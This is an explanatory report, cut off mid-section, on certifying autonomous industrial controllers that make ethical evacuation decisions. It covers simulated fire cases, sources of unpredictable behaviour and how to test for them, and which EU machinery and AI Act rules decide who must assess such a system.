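# Certifying autonomous industrial systems that make ethical decisions

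## The system to be certified and the ideas needed to follow the work

An autonomous industrial plant is a factory in which a control system runs the machines and the building with little human direction. If a fire breaks out, the system can sound an alarm and also tell people which exit to take, because its sensors show where the fire is and where each worker stands. Its choice of exit affects people differently. The exit that saves most of the workforce may lie on the far side of the smoke for a few workers, and someone who would have reached the nearest door alive may die on the way to another. An autonomous train with a fire on board must make a similar choice about where to stop. The ethical decision component is the part of such a system that chooses between actions by weighing their effects on people or by applying moral rules. Before a factory or a railway relies on this component,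 somebody has to show that it is acceptable, and certification is the organised way of doing so.

### Certification and functional safety

Certification needs a requirement, evidence, an assessor and a decision. For a metal press, the requirement may be that the press stops before a hand can reach the closing tool. The maker gathers evidence by measuring how long the press takes to stop and how far the light beam that detects the hand is from the tool. An assessor, who may work for the maker or for an outside organisation, checks the measurements. The decision may be to approve the press, refuse it, or approve it for certain uses only. Each step takes work, but everyone agrees on the harm to be prevented. For a system that gives evacuation advice, the requirement itself is hard to define. Nobody can test "send the workers to the best exit" until somebody has settled what makes an exit best,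 for whom, and on what information.

The stopping circuit of the press belongs to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. A fire door that has to unlock when a smoke detector trips depends on functional safety, because it protects people only if the detector, wiring, software and lock all work at that moment. A door that protects people only by being thick needs no control system. Unlocking the door is a safety function, meaning one meant to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property. Engineers grade safety functions by the reliability they need, using the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in the international standard IEC 61508. At SIL 1, a function that acts only on demand may fail dangerously between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. At SIL 4, the strictest level, the range is between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000.

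The scale is a poor fit for a system that guides workers out of a burning building, even though this reduces a risk to people and so seems to be a safety function too. A lock that stays shut has failed, and engineers can count such failures. An evacuation controller may run exactly as its programmers intended, on sound hardware, and still send people the wrong way because the simulation it relied on was poor. Or it may send them the way that came out best in the simulation, and the people concerned may reject how it weighed their lives. A failure rate for the controller is therefore meaningless until someone has defined what counts as a failure.

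In the European Union, the legal form of certification is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. For many products, the manufacturer carries it out. For others, the law requires an outside organisation, which is called a notified body if an EU state has designated it for the purpose. The route an evacuation controller must take depends on several laws and how they are interpreted.

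### The ethical controller

The evacuation example comes from Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*. The systems in the title include plants, trains and similar systems in which machines, software and people act together. Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose giving them a controller that draws on both deontology, which judges an action by whether it obeys moral rules, and consequentialism, which judges it by its results.

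A decision that follows a rule is easy to explain after an accident, and the rule helps a court work out who was responsible. But designers cannot write a rule for every situation, and two rules may contradict each other. Calculating consequences works better in unexpected situations, but somebody has to put numbers on the outcomes and decide how far ahead to look. It can also lead to decisions that society rejects or that experts cannot explain. The controller combines the two approaches so that each partly offsets the other's weaknesses.

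The controller monitors events and the system's internal state, and a classifier sorts each combination of the two. If the situation is normal and carries no ethical risk, the controller uses strategy 1, which is ordinary safety engineering. A safety filter limits the command, for instance by capping a speed.

If the classifier recognises the situation and people's interests are at stake, the controller follows strategy 2. It first consults a set of deontological rules, most of which have a legal basis. If the rules permit only one action, the controller takes it. If they permit several or none, the controller compares the consequences of the candidate actions by testing them in a digital twin, a simulation of the actual system that runs on its live data. It then picks the permitted action with the best predicted result or, if no action is permitted, the one that limits the ethical risk most.

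Strategy 3 is for situations that the classifier cannot place. By definition, no rule applies to them, so the controller simulates each default behaviour the designers prepared and carries out the best.

Whenever simulation has played a part in a decision, the controller records the decision before acting on it, together with the data and steps that led to it, so that investigators can reconstruct why the system acted as it did. Designers can also use the record to review an unfamiliar situation, confirm or correct the response, and add the situation to the classifier, both in that system and in the rest of the fleet. These additions gradually reduce the use of strategy 3, which Trentesaux and Karnouskos want to run as seldom as possible, but they also complicate certification, because the classifier in service after a few years is no longer the one that passed the assessment. The design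 also provides for offline training by trial and error on automatically generated scenarios, including dilemmas, so some of the controller's behaviour may come from learning. It does not require a record of decisions that the rules settle alone, although an investigator would want those as well.

Fire is only one use. The paper lists nine behaviours that an ethical industrial system might have, and most of them are more modest:

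- When a person lies motionless on the floor, the system alerts managers, asks people nearby to help and gathers data for the medical staff.
- It alerts managers when somebody's body temperature passes 39 °C.
- It adjusts how a collaborative robot works with a tired operator, and informs managers.
- In an emergency it advises people on the best way to the safest place.
- It guides firefighters to the wounded.
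- If a machine behaves unexpectedly and may hurt someone, the system halts it safely and alerts an operator.
- It tells a team leader when a worker makes too many movements that strain the body.
- It controls production so that heat and noise stay within comfortable limits.
- It informs the security guard when two or more workers shout, run or fight.

Safety assessors are already familiar with decisions to halt a dangerous machine. Most of the system's other decisions depend on watching people closely. The paper describes this as a paradox, because the system has to monitor workers in detail to treat them ethically, and that monitoring puts their privacy at risk.

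Trentesaux and Karnouskos argue that, for such a system to behave ethically, the system as a whole must decide and act according to the expectations of everyone its activities involve or affect. They add that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole, and that different groups' expectations may conflict, in which case somebody must broker a consensus or set an order of priority. An assessor therefore needs to do more than test the ethical decision component on a bench, and needs to ask other affected people, as well as the plant's owner, what the component ought to do.

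### The burning train and the burning plant

Two case studies show the controller at work, the train for strategy 2 and the plant for strategy 3.

On a railway today the rule "emergency stop in case of fire" leaves something to the driver. It does not mean stopping that very second, and a sensible driver will avoid halting on a high bridge or in a tunnel, where evacuation is dangerous. An autonomous train has nobody on board to use that discretion. Suppose the alarm goes off in a tunnel. If the train stops at once, the passengers may be unable to get away from the fire and smoke. If it drives on, the fire has time to spread through coaches whose doors are shut. The designers have foreseen this and given the train three permissible rules: stop immediately, stop at the end of the tunnel, or stop 300 metres beyond it. (They are "rules" only in a loose sense, since the train can obey just one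 of them. They work as a menu.)

The digital twin chooses among the three rules. It is a small program in NetLogo, a tool for simulating many simple agents. It starts from the positions of the passengers, the location and condition of the train, and a map of the line. For the immediate stop, it opens the doors at once and the simulated passengers head for safe spots in the tunnel. For the other two rules, the fire and the passengers first move about inside the closed train until it stops.

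In the plant, two fires start at the same time, perhaps through sabotage or because two machines overload. The designers had planned for a single fire, so the classifier has no entry for the event and the controller goes to its default behaviours. The first is standard practice: sound the alarm, open all the doors and leave the workers to find the nearest exit. The other three sound the alarm and advise everyone to leave by the west, the east or the north door. The simulation held 90 passengers in the train and 37 workers in the plant, with these results:

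| Case | Option | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop at once | 63 | 27 |
| Train | Stop at the tunnel's end | 84 | 6 |
| Train | Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Plant | Alarm, all doors open | 28 | 9 |
| Plant | Alarm, advice to go west | 32 | 5 |
| Plant | Alarm, advice to go east | 12 | 25 |
| Plant | Alarm, advice to go north | 21 | 16 |

The train therefore stops at the end of the tunnel, and the plant sends its workers west.

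Trentesaux and Karnouskos conclude that leaving such mechanisms out can lead to loss of life, and by these figures it leads to the loss of 21 lives in the train and four in the plant. The train's two later stopping points differ by one casualty, or one passenger in ninety. The paper gives a single count for each option, with no spread over repeated runs, so this difference is too small to justify preferring either.

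Compared with a plain alarm, the best advice saves four more people and the worst kills sixteen more. A controller that picks the wrong door is therefore far more dangerous than one that gives no advice, and according to the paper, a single faulty sensor feeding the twin could cause a wrong choice. The totals also don't show who dies. The five casualties of the westward route need not be among the nine who would have died under the plain alarm. Any who are not were put in danger by the advice itself, which makes the choice of route an ethical decision as well as an optimisation.

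The unknown situation, two simultaneous fires, may not be so unknown, since a competent hazard analysis would probably have listed it. The default behaviours are also specific to fires. The system must still recognise that it is dealing with a fire, and its twin must be able to simulate it. A leak of toxic gas would require other defaults and another model, so strategy 3 works only for the kinds of emergency that the designers foresaw.

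Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledge that the fire model is simple and lacks realism, and that the simulated people only react to what is around them. They warn against reading the results as predictions, since their aim was to illustrate the controller. They also assume that every worker in the plant follows the advice. Real workers may not, and the margin of four lives is small enough to disappear if some of them turn back for a colleague or head for the door they know.

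Casualties are the only measure, and the model counts a person as dead once the temperature around them passes a threshold. It leaves out injuries and smoke, though the danger of choking in the tunnel is part of the motivation for the train case. The two researchers defend the measure by arguing that societies everywhere want to minimise loss of life in such an emergency and consider this more important than preventing material damage. They grant that cultures may disagree on what to value in less clear-cut situations, and that no one has settled how far into the future to count. The controller also has to finish its simulations while the fire spreads, and repeat them as the situation changes. The paper does not report how long even these simple simulations took.

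### The "fuzzy parts"

According to Trentesaux and Karnouskos, most of the hardware for such a controller already exists, such as indoor positioning, wearable devices and video monitoring. The pieces must still be combined in a way that allows the whole to be certified, including its "fuzzy parts that integrate ethical decision-making". They add that guaranteeing deterministic behaviour and certifying that it complies with regulation and with the ethical constraints engineers have built in are both challenging.

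"Fuzzy" has a technical meaning in control engineering. Fuzzy logic is reasoning in which a statement such as "the smoke is dense" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and a fuzzy controller computes its output from such degrees. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) applies the technique to ethical decision models. The evacuation controller does not use fuzzy logic. It consists of a classifier, rules and a simulation, and the word "fuzzy" appears nowhere else in its paper. The remark most likely means "vague" and refers to the parts of the system whose criteria nobody has yet defined precisely. The distinction matters to a certifier because fuzzy rules are exact mathematical functions that an analyst can examine, whereas a vague moral criterion must be made precise first.

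A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. A system is predictable if people can know in advance how it will behave in the situations that will occur. A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. For example, an evacuation controller could be deterministic even though no one could say which door it would choose in a fire that no one had simulated.

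Industry has long taken both properties for granted. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing on autonomous rail, point out that the functional safety standards for railways (EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129) were originally based on mainly deterministic systems, whose output one can predict from the inputs. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, describe the same expectation from inside the engineering company ABB. Its customers are used to hardware and software that run reliably and deterministically for five to ten years or longer, whereas AI's output varies and its behaviour over the system's lifetime is uncertain. They observe that plant operators will switch a system off the first time it gives a false answer they cannot explain. If operators did this to an evacuation controller, it could no longer help people escape.

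### From paper to plant

No research published in 2025 or 2026 appears to describe an ethical controller of this kind in use in a plant or on a train. Makers of evacuation-guidance products do not always publish their designs, so a simpler version may already be in use. Tan and Hoffmann still treat industrial systems with this much autonomy as a promising area for future research and application.

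Part of the reason is lack of interest. In *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Trentesaux and Karnouskos found that engineering teams often regard ethical behaviour as an add-on. They later reported that their talks with the rail industry focused on image detection, power control and energy management, and hardly touched on the decisions a driverless train would make. Few researchers have studied the subject either. For *The emergence of ethics engineering in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Leitão and Karnouskos searched the Scopus database and found 3,815 papers on ethics in AI and related systems, of which 68 dealt directly with industrial ones.

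Existing work includes little testing. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for giving machines moral judgement. Nearly half the papers it examined on top-down methods, which start from stated principles as the evacuation controller does, contained no evaluation. Researchers who did run experiments usually devised the test scenarios themselves. The two fire cases are above average by that standard, but they still fall far short of evidence an assessor could accept.

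Two designs from 2026 have come further, each in a different respect. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built software that makes a robot follow written ethical rules while it works. Their robot helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with diet and exercise. The team tested the software in simulation and, as a proof of concept, on a real robot, and found that checking the rules took almost no computing time. The setting is much less dangerous than a fire, and the nine rules cover matters such as when to encourage a patient and when to call a nurse.

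The other design is closer to an industrial system. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) uses a trained language model to screen a robot arm's tasks. The model takes a description of the task as input, and the software computes a risk score from the model's output. If the score reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. The robot was tested only in simulation. On a test set of everyday moral situations, the model classified about 73% correctly, but it accepted 419 of the 1,285 cases it should have flagged, about one in three. The lowest level on the SIL scale allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands, though the comparison is rough because error rates on written examples are not rates of failure on demand.

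## Finding what makes the behaviour unpredictable

Engineers often say "deterministic" when they mean that they know what a system will do, or that they have tested it in every case. These are three separate properties, and a certifier who confuses them will ask for the wrong evidence.

A fire-door controller that reads four smoke detectors and three door switches, each either on or off, has 128 possible input combinations. A technician can try them all in an afternoon, so the controller is exhaustively testable. If the detectors are replaced with four sensors that each report one of 4,096 smoke levels, the sensor readings alone can combine in about 281 trillion ways, and a computer running a million tests a second would need nearly nine years to try them all. The controller is still deterministic, and it may be just as predictable. If its program closes a door whenever any reading passes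 a fixed limit, an engineer can work out what it will do in every case after testing only a few.

Nor does randomness always spoil predictability. Suppose a controller finds two exits equally safe and picks one by lot. It is not deterministic, but the plant's owner knows in advance that the workers will go to a safe exit. (Exhaustive testing does become harder, because a single run no longer settles what the controller does with a given input.)

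Certifiers have traditionally required determinism. Burger and Jones (2011), in *Towards the certification of non-deterministic control systems for safety-critical applications*, noted that the criteria of the time excluded non-deterministic control altogether. Taken literally, such a ban would exclude a controller that chooses at random between two safe exits, but allow a deterministic program whose choices nobody can foresee. Burger and Jones wanted to use several independent controllers to keep non-deterministic behaviour within safe bounds. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, consider software reliable to the extent that it makes good decisions in all situations, which is closer to what people need from an evacuation controller. They add that most existing standards barely cover autonomy or uncertainty.

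Trentesaux and Karnouskos give two reasons why industrial systems are unpredictable. Many people and machines make decisions and interact at once, and the surroundings produce events that no designer can list beforehand. Designers can add AI that learns and adapts to handle these events, but that makes the system itself harder to predict.

An assessor can narrow down the cause by replaying a recorded input. If the outputs differ, the cause is randomness, arithmetic, timing or something the system has stored. If the output stays the same on replay but changes when the input is altered slightly, the input lies near a decision boundary.

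### Fixed functions with sharp edges

A fuzzy controller is a fixed function, but a tiny change in its input can still reverse its decision. Suppose one has to close an escape route when the smoke gets too dense. A sensor reports a smoke level *s* between 2 and 6. The smoke is "high" to the degree *h* = (*s* − 2)/4 and "low" to the degree 1 − *h*. These two straight lines are the membership functions, the curves that turn a measured value into a degree of truth. One rule gives high smoke a danger score of 0.8, another gives low smoke 0.2, and the controller averages the two scores, weighted by the degrees:

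danger = 0.8*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = 0.2 + 0.6*h*

It closes the route if the danger is 0.5 or above.

At a reading of 3.9, *h* is 0.475 and the danger is 0.485, so the route stays open. At 4.1, *h* is 0.525 and the danger is 0.515, so the route closes. The decision reverses without any randomness, because the danger score rises smoothly by 0.03 and crosses the 0.5 threshold. Real sensors are noisy, though. If the true level is 3.9 and the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of readings will reach 4.0. A controller that took an independent reading every second would close the route about eight times a minute and reopen it each time.

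To find such a boundary, a tester sweeps the reading from 2 to 6 in small steps, notes where the decision changes, and then adds realistic noise around that point. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. The controller might close the route at a danger of 0.55 and reopen it only below 0.45, which correspond to smoke levels of about 4.33 and 3.67. Ordinary noise will rarely be large enough to cross both thresholds. However, the decision now depends on the past, so at a level of 4.0 an open route stays open and a closed one stays closed. The controller is still deterministic, because the definition includes its internal state, but the tester has to test that level starting from both an open and a closed route.

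The boundary between decisions is harder to see when there are more inputs. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) describes a care robot that a user asks to open the curtains. The robot refuses if the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. It estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, each at one of three levels, so the rules have to cover 81 combinations. Each rule assigns a distress value of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the robot opens the curtains if the weighted average of these values exceeds 0.6. In the paper's example, the average is 0.635. Whether a small error in the blood pressure reading changes the decision depends on the other three inputs. An analyst can still calculate the boundary because every part of the function is written down.

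Assadi and Inverardi justify the cut-off by arguing that the "high distress" region dominates above 0.6. Their formula does not quite support this. When only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.6 means that the medium rules carry two-thirds of the weight. There may be good ethical reasons for opening the curtains at such a low score, but they do not follow from the formula.

A trained neural network is also a fixed function once its weights have stopped changing. It turns the input numbers into a score for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score. If the top two scores are close, a small change in the input can change the answer. Unlike the fuzzy controller, the network may have thousands of inputs, and many changes too small to notice can add up. For example, a score might be a simple sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every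 pixel by 0.001, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the score by 1. Moving the pixels by the same amount in random directions typically shifts it by only 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but the example shows why testing with random noise is not enough and the tester also has to search deliberately for small changes that alter the output.

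Designers can require a minimum gap between the top two scores and treat any input with a smaller gap as unrecognised. If the plant's classifier were a trained network, these inputs could go to strategy 3, the simulation of default behaviours. The controller would then use strategy 3 more often, which its designers wanted to avoid. The minimum gap would also miss inputs that the network misclassifies with a high score.

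### One model, one input, several answers

Large language models can give different answers to the same input. A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. For every position, it calculates the probability of each candidate token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Setting the temperature parameter to zero turns sampling off, so the software always picks the most probable token and the output should be the same every time.

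Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the company published in September 2025, explains why this happens.

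Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server's answers to the same request vary because it handles several users' requests together, which is called batching, and its software chooses a different order of addition depending on how many there are. The same set of requests would produce the same answers, but each user controls only one request in the set. A common explanation, also given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), was that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

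The company fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order stays the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that rounding errors rarely change a token, because the leading candidate is usually far enough ahead, but that once one token differs, the rest of the text quickly diverges. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie: in one run the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. To measure the effect on accuracy, they ran the same models in twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across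 the set-ups of about nine percentage points with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with a 32-bit one.

Software makers quickly adopted the batching remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and its rival vLLM also has one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both, varying the batch size, how the server splits a long prompt, whether it reads or generates text, and whether it reuses earlier results. With one model, three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test, but with another, all four produced mismatches in every category. The tests compared the bit patterns of the scores, so a mismatch did not necessarily change the generated text. Even so, a certifier could not rely on the label "deterministic" alone.

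Vosti comes with a machine-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it runs more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. The guarantee assumes a fixed model and configuration, so a new graphics card or a software update may invalidate it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates among the things that change numerical results. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) adds the number format and points out that such differences matter for exact replay and audit trails. An investigator who replays a recorded decision on a newer machine may get a different answer from the original.

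Determinism also slows a shared server. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed a deterministic answer to ten that did not, SGLang produced 415 tokens a second with its deterministic mode on and 931 with it off. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in a fixed order and redoes whatever does not match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, and reports higher speed than their method when every request needs determinism. A simpler option for a plant is to run the model on its own computer, one request at a time, with hardware and software that nobody changes without a new test.

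*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference on the grounds that variation is valuable in itself. The argument has some merit for certifiers, because if a model always returns the same answer, they cannot see when another answer was almost as likely. Testers can leave the variation on to find these cases, and switch it off for operation.

The robot-arm governor described earlier contains a language model, unlike the published evacuation controller. If the model runs on a shared server and the governor's risk score is close to the threshold, other people's requests could affect whether the arm moves.

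### Seeds and deadlines in a simulation

Many simulations use random numbers, for example to decide which way a simulated worker turns in a crowd. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same run. NetLogo, the tool used for the plant's digital twin, generates its random numbers this way and normally has its simulated people act in random order.

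Fixing the seed makes the twin repeatable, but the result is still only one of many possible outcomes. In the train case, the two later stopping points differed by one passenger. Suppose their true averages differ by that amount and repeated runs of each have a standard deviation of three passengers. A single run of each option would then put them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. Averaging 49 runs of each would reduce the error rate to about 5%. A tester can measure how much the seed matters by running each option with many seeds and counting how often the preferred option changes.

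Running more simulations takes time, which is limited in a fire. For *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu built a small wheeled robot that simulates the results of its possible actions and chooses again every half second. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each half second. Each action needed ten seconds of simulated events, so there was time to test about 30 actions. A processor half as fast would have time for only 15, and the best action could be among those left out. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a later version simulated only a sample of the possible actions, so its decision also depended on which actions were in the sample.

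The load on the computer can make results vary even when every simulation finishes. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated identical scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. The position of a car or pedestrian differed by up to 59 cm from its average over the runs. It stayed within 1 cm, the limit they considered acceptable, only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the simulation stopped at the first collision. A busy computer can change the order and timing of the work. They do not blame rounding itself, because the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors if it works in the same order. The computers in a burning plant may be busy with alarms and video, so a tester should run the twin under that kind of load.

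Controllers can add randomness of their own. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied an industrial lift dispatcher made by Orona. Its simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher uses a randomised search to find good lift assignments, so the same day's passengers can produce different lift movements. Valle and colleagues also tested a small rover, where most of the variation came from the simulator and from delays in messages between programs. In both cases, a test that passes once may fail the next time. They found that cutting a failing test down to the events that cause the failure often made it fail more consistently, which helps engineers reproduce the fault.

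When repeated runs disagree, the tester has to find out whether the cause is chance or a change between runs, such as memory filling up. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the turning point test. The tester lists a measurement, such as the evacuation time, in the order of the runs and counts the turning points, which are values higher or lower than both their neighbours. If the values vary only by chance, about two-thirds of them will be turning points, or roughly 65 in 100 runs. A far lower count suggests a drift, which averaging over more runs will not remove.

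A designer can control most of this unpredictability by fixing the number of simulations per option, recording the seeds, reserving a processor for the digital twin and setting a default action in case the deadline passes. These measures do not make up for a poor model. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites studies in which failures found in one driving simulator did not appear in another. Likewise, two digital twins of the same plant could each be perfectly repeatable yet recommend different doors.

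### Learning after release

A system that learns in service can change its answer because its function has changed. *A Vision of Applied Ethics in Industrial Cyber-Physical Sytems* makes the general point that evolving knowledge makes such systems harder to validate during development.

A person approves every addition to the plant controller's classifier, but an approved change can still have side effects. Suppose the classifier matches each new event to the most similar one on file. After a steam leak, the designers add "hot vapour near machine 4" and mark it as harmless. The next small fire near machine 4 may now resemble the steam leak more than any fire on file, even though the fire entries have not changed. A plant without the update would still recognise the fire.

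To catch such effects, a tester keeps a library of past situations, replays all of it after each update and examines every changed decision. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because it can rise even when an update introduces a new error. The operator can also freeze the classifier between assessments and number each version, but known gaps then take longer to fix. Whether supervised additions of this kind count as "self-evolving behaviour" under EU machinery law is a separate legal question.

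### The physical world

The rescue robot of Winfield and colleagues shows how a simple rule can produce results its designers did not expect. Other robots played people in danger, driving towards a square "hole", 60 cm across, that existed only in the software. The rescuer followed one rule. If its choice of action made no difference to a person's safety, it took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action least unsafe for the person, which could mean driving into their path to turn them away from the hole. With one robot in danger, the rescue succeeded in every run.

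The team then sent two robots towards the hole, both at the same distance from it. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports that over 33 runs the rescuer saved one robot in 16, both in three and neither in 14. The paper's percentages agree, with at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%. The rescuer therefore saved neither robot in 42% of runs, although it had time to save one. With only 33 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is wide, from about 27% to 59%.

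Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes the failures to the half-second cycle. The rescuer recalculated everything in each cycle and kept no memory of its previous choice. It would set off towards one robot, switch to the other, and lose so much time that both reached the hole.

The paper attributes the successes to chance. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes predicted danger for one of them first. By the time the other was in danger too, the rescuer was already well on its way. If the experiment had been made more repeatable, with a perfectly symmetrical start, the rescuer would presumably have failed far more often.

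To find this unpredictability, testers have to repeat the whole scenario with the small differences in position and timing that occur in reality, and include cases where two options are almost equally good. Running the decision software twice on the same input would not have revealed it. The remedy is for the rescuer to continue its current rescue unless switching brings a clear advantage, which is similar to the double threshold for smoke. Winfield and colleagues considered a rule for choosing between the two robots but deliberately left it out because they thought it needed ethical rather than engineering grounds.

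The plant controller could fail in the same way. It repeats its simulations as the fire spreads, and if two exits are nearly equal, its advice could change from west to north and back while workers turn round in the smoke. Its designers could let the advice change only when another exit would save at least two more people. Somebody would have to justify that number, since it means accepting one extra expected death to avoid the confusion of changing the advice.

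### Why a repeatable decision can still be wrong

In the simulation by Trentesaux and Karnouskos, a program that always sends the 37 workers east would kill 25 of them, even though it is deterministic, predictable and easy to test exhaustively.

Chance and colleagues make the same distinction for simulators, using "precision" for agreement between repeated runs and "accuracy" for agreement with reality. Fixing the seed makes the digital twin perfectly precise but no more accurate. Qin and colleagues likewise state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce output that differs from what the model should produce. Even if the twin predicted every casualty correctly, that would not establish whether counting casualties is the right way to choose an exit.

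Repeatability is still useful because it lets an engineer reproduce a failure and check that a repair has worked, and it lets an investigator replay a decision after an accident. The table lists the tests and remedies for each source of unpredictability and shows which sources the plant controller has.

| Source | Test that reveals it | Remedy | In the plant controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a fuzzy score | Sweep the inputs, then add sensor noise near the boundary | Separate thresholds for closing and reopening | No fuzzy logic, but near-equal exits have a similar effect |
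| Neural network near a boundary | Search for small input changes that alter the output | Treat near-ties as unrecognised | Only if the classifier is a neural network |
| Sampling, batching and rounding | Repeat one input under different loads and on different hardware | No sampling, a fixed order of addition, unchanged hardware and software | No language model; rounding could affect a neural classifier |
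| Random seeds | Run each option with many seeds | Compare averages over many runs | Very likely, in the digital twin |
| Deadlines and computer load | Run the twin on a busy or slower computer | Reserved processor, fixed number of runs, default action | Yes |
| Learning after release | Replay past situations after each update | Frozen, numbered versions | Yes, through additions to the classifier |
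| Variation in the physical world | Repeat whole scenarios with small differences | Change course only for a clear advantage | Yes |

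## Finding which laws apply and who must assess the system

Once a manufacturer knows what makes its controller unpredictable, it has to find out whether it may assess the controller itself or must have an outside body do it. In the European Union, the answer depends on five questions, taken in order because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. What product is the system in law?
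2. Does the ethical decision component fulfil a safety function?
3. Does the component use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour?
4. Which assessment procedure follows?
5. From what date does each rule apply?

Two European Union laws mostly determine which rules apply and who must assess the system. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risks they pose. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both laws, so older guidance is often wrong about how they apply together.

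### Machinery, building or workplace

The Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a specific application and a drive system other than human or animal effort. A press and a motor-driven fire door both fit this definition. Machines that work together as a whole under common control count as one, so a complete production line can legally be a single machine. A controller that reads smoke detectors and plays messages to workers through loudspeakers has no moving parts, so it is not machinery by itself.

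The system may still be a safety component, which the Regulation covers as a product in its own right and which may consist only of software. If a supplier sells a production-line evacuation module that stops the conveyors and opens the motor-driven doors in a fire, that module probably qualifies. A system that guides people out of the building in any fire is unlikely to qualify, because it belongs to the building and not to a machine.

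The plant controller does both kinds of work, so its maker should list and classify its functions. Commands to machines and motor-driven doors come under machinery law, and advice to people comes under workplace and building law. This split holds only if engineers can separate the functions. If one simulation produces both the advice and the door commands, an error in it affects both, so the maker should treat the simulation as part of the machinery safety function.

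Two EU directives from 1989 govern the advice. Directive 89/391/EEC obliges employers to organise evacuation, and Directive 89/654/EEC requires emergency routes that lead as directly as possible to the open air or a safe area. National fire and building codes add their own rules, and smoke detectors and alarms come under the law on construction products. None of these laws provides for certifying software that chooses between exits, though an inspector may ask the employer why it sent workers past a nearer door. As a result, a component that tells 37 people which door to use may need no outside assessment, even though one that unlocks a single door may need it.

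Machinery law still applies when a plant owner writes the software in-house. The European Union treats anyone who makes machinery or a safety component for their own use as its manufacturer, so an owner who builds a controller has the same duties as a supplier who sells one. A controller that also operates the lifts may come under the Lifts Directive, and the AI Act still applies directly to high-risk AI in lifts.

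### Plants that supply water, gas, heat or power

A system can also be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use, whatever product it belongs to. Annex III lists these uses. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

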